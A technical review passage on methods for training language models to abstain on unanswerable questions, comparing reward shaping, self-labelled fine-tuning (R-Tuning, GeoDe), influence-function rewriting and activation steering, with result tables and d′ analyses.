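*Abstain-R1*'s reward clearly shows the difference between readiness to abstain and discrimination between answerable and unanswerable questions. On an answerable question, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" scores 0.3, and correctly stating what is missing adds 0.7.

Suppose a model answers 60% of answerable questions correctly and always correctly identifies what information is missing from unanswerable ones. If p is its probability that a question is answerable, answering earns 0.6p on average and abstaining earns (1 − p) − p, so abstaining is better when p is below 0.38. Without the penalty for wrongly saying "I don't know", the threshold would be 0.62. The penalty changes how sure the model should be before it answers, but gives it no new information about which questions are answerable.

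The paper's results fit this. They come from a test set of about 2,900 questions drawn from the same sources as some of the training data.

| Model, all 3B | Abstains, unanswerable (%) | Abstains, answerable (%) | d′ | Accuracy, answerable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 9.4 | 18.8 | −0.43 | 48.8 |
| Untuned, five examples in the prompt | 59.2 | 23.2 | 0.97 | 50.4 |
| Supervised training only | 51.9 | 17.3 | 0.99 | 55.4 |
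| Longer supervised training | 78.4 | 24.1 | 1.49 | 47.1 |
| Full method without the penalty | 82.4 | 36.2 | 1.28 | 46.1 |
| Full method | 68.1 | 20.4 | 1.30 | 57.2 |

Removing the penalty raised abstention on both kinds of question and left d′ almost unchanged. A version with half the penalty had a d′ of 1.10, so differences of 0.2 between training runs may not mean much.

The untuned model abstained more often on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, but five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised its d′ to 0.97. Its poor result without examples was therefore probably due mostly to misinterpreting the task. The full method gained about 0.3 over the prompted model, close to its gain on the Minecraft questions. On Abstain-QA, a benchmark not used in training, it gained about 0.2 over the untuned model.

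Longer supervised training on worked solutions from a much larger model gave the highest d′, meaning that the model was best at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, but its accuracy was ten points lower than the full method's. A version trained without any unanswerable questions answered 67.5% of the answerable ones correctly, ten points more than the full method, but it almost never abstained.

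### Labeling questions by the model's own mistakes

*R-Tuning* and its successors train on questions without passages and derive the labels from the model's own answers. The untuned model first answers every training question. Questions it answers correctly count as known and keep the correct answer as their target, while the rest count as unknown and have their target changed to "I don't know".

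The labels are noisy, since a model can guess right or fail on a question it usually gets right. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, compare ways of cleaning them. A stricter version of *R-Tuning* samples ten answers per question and keeps only questions that the model gets right every time or wrong every time. Their own method, GeoDe, uses the model's internal activations **x** after it has read a question. They train a linear classifier to predict from **x** whether the answer will be right, and compute how far each question lies from the classifier's boundary:

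distance = (**w** · **x** + b) / ‖**w**‖

Here **w** and b are the classifier's learned weights and offset. The sign of the distance determines whether the question counts as known, and training uses only the quarter of questions farthest from the boundary. The classifier did little better than chance near the boundary.

An and colleagues trained on trivia questions from TriviaQA and tested on TriviaQA and three other datasets. SciQ contains science exam questions, and SimpleQA contains factual questions chosen because they were hard for GPT-4. The score is the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, one for answering known questions and one for abstaining on unknown ones. "Prompt" means the model was only told to say when it didn't know.

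| Test | Llama 3 8B: prompt | *R-Tuning* | GeoDe | Qwen3 8B: prompt | *R-Tuning* | GeoDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 48.8 | 74.4 | 77.1 | 63.2 | 75.0 | 77.6 |
| Natural Questions | 58.7 | 58.7 | 64.0 | 59.8 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| SciQ | 10.4 | 63.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 59.3 | 59.8 |
| SimpleQA | 23.8 | 25.4 | 30.7 | 19.5 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

*R-Tuning* helped a great deal on the kind of question it was trained on and usually little elsewhere. The exception is Llama on SciQ, where the prompted model hardly abstained on the questions it got wrong. On Natural Questions, *R-Tuning* did no better than prompting for either model. It raised Llama's F1 for abstaining from 56.3 to 78.1 but lowered its F1 for answering from 61.4 to 47.0, which again looks like a greater readiness to abstain. GeoDe did somewhat better than *R-Tuning* on every dataset, so cleaner labels seem to help.

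The mix of training examples also affects how readily a model abstains. An and colleagues fixed the training set at 20,000 questions and varied the share that kept their correct answers. As that share rose, the model gave more correct answers and more wrong ones.

Tests with only unanswerable questions can't show how well a model still answers questions it knows. After *R-Tuning*, Llama abstained on 98.3% of questions about made-up entities and 98.1% of questions that nobody can answer, but its F1 for answering known questions on SimpleQA was 14.6. Qwen abstained on 78.2% of the questions about made-up entities after *R-Tuning*, compared with 85.9% with a prompt alone.

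Another experiment by An and colleagues gives better evidence of discrimination. They supplied a passage containing the answer and counted a question as unknown if the untuned model still got it wrong. Without abstention training, 71.2% of the answers were right and 28.8% were wrong. After *R-Tuning*, 61.0% were right, 11.8% were wrong, and the model abstained on the remaining 27.2%. Random abstention at that rate would have removed about 19 points of correct answers and 8 of wrong ones, whereas *R-Tuning* removed about 10 points of correct answers and 17 of wrong ones. The tuned model had learned something about when it was likely to be wrong, and this carried over from questions without passages to questions with them.

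But all of those abstentions are over-abstentions by the standard of evidence sufficiency, because the passage always contained the answer. Training a model on its own mistakes teaches it to predict those mistakes, whether or not the passage has enough evidence to answer the question.

### Tracing abstention to training examples

Instead of comparing whole training sets, researchers can ask which individual examples make a model abstain. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, did this with influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. They took 300 questions that call for abstention, mostly because nobody knows the answer or because the question assumes something false. They defined f as the average log-probability that the model assigns to abstaining replies. The influence of a training example i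 is then

influence(i) = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇Lᵢ

where Lᵢ is the training loss on that example and H is here the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which Luo and colleagues approximate. A positive influence means that giving the example more weight should make abstention more likely.

The rankings look sensible. One high-influence example is a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, followed by a refusal on the grounds that she is fictional. An example at the other end of the rankings is a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", followed by a vague comparison.

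Luo and colleagues then retrained four models of one to seven billion parameters, each time changing 2.5% of the training data. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the replies in those examples worked much better. Changing the replies to abstentions made the model abstain more, and changing them to answers made it abstain less. Both effects were larger than with randomly chosen examples.

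This experiment shows that changing a small share of the replies can noticeably change how often a model abstains, and that the choice of examples matters. It is weaker evidence about where the abstention came from. If a few examples had taught the behavior, deleting them should have reduced it, unless other examples taught the same thing or the estimates were poor. The main measure, recall on unanswerable questions, would also rise just as much if the rewritten replies had made the model more likely to abstain on every question. Adding answerable counterparts and scoring the results by d′ could distinguish better recognition of unanswerable questions from a general increase in abstention.

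### Directions inside the model

Lavi and colleagues' direction for unanswerable questions raised abstention on answerable ones almost as much. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found the same problem with more tightly controlled examples. They built pairs of questions that differ in one phrase, for three causes of abstention:

- **Ambiguity:** asking when the film *Casino Royale* came out, with or without the year that says which film is meant.
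- **Missing knowledge:** asking who wrote a real novel or an invented one.
- **Harm:** asking for instructions on picking a lock or on planning meals.

For each cause, they computed a direction in the activations of Qwen3-4B by subtracting averages, as Lavi and colleagues did. They then added or subtracted it while the model answered other questions. In the middle layers, adding a direction increased abstention on questions that called for it, except harmful requests, which the model already always refused. Adding any of the three directions also increased abstention on ordinary questions. Subtracting a direction made the model abstain less. Random directions had no such effect.

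The matched pairs seem to have been worth the effort, because directions computed from unrelated sets of questions, as in most earlier work on refusal, had a consistently weaker effect. The average difference between two unmatched sets includes any other differences between them, much as an NEI class taken from another source contains cues specific to that source.

Adding the direction for one cause also changed abstention for the others, so Itai and colleagues conclude that the directions share a component. Like Lavi and colleagues' direction, that component might represent only a readiness to decline. The experiment shows that these directions affect abstention, but it can't show that the model normally uses them to detect missing information.

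The pairs for missing knowledge also contain a cue, because the question that calls for abstention always has an invented name where the other has a real one. The direction may therefore partly represent unfamiliar names. A model can recognize every name in a question and still lack the fact it needs, as with most hard NEI examples. Researchers could look for a direction that represents evidence sufficiency by keeping the question fixed and changing one fact in an accompanying passage. Adding that direction should then have more effect on borderline passages than on those that clearly settle the question.
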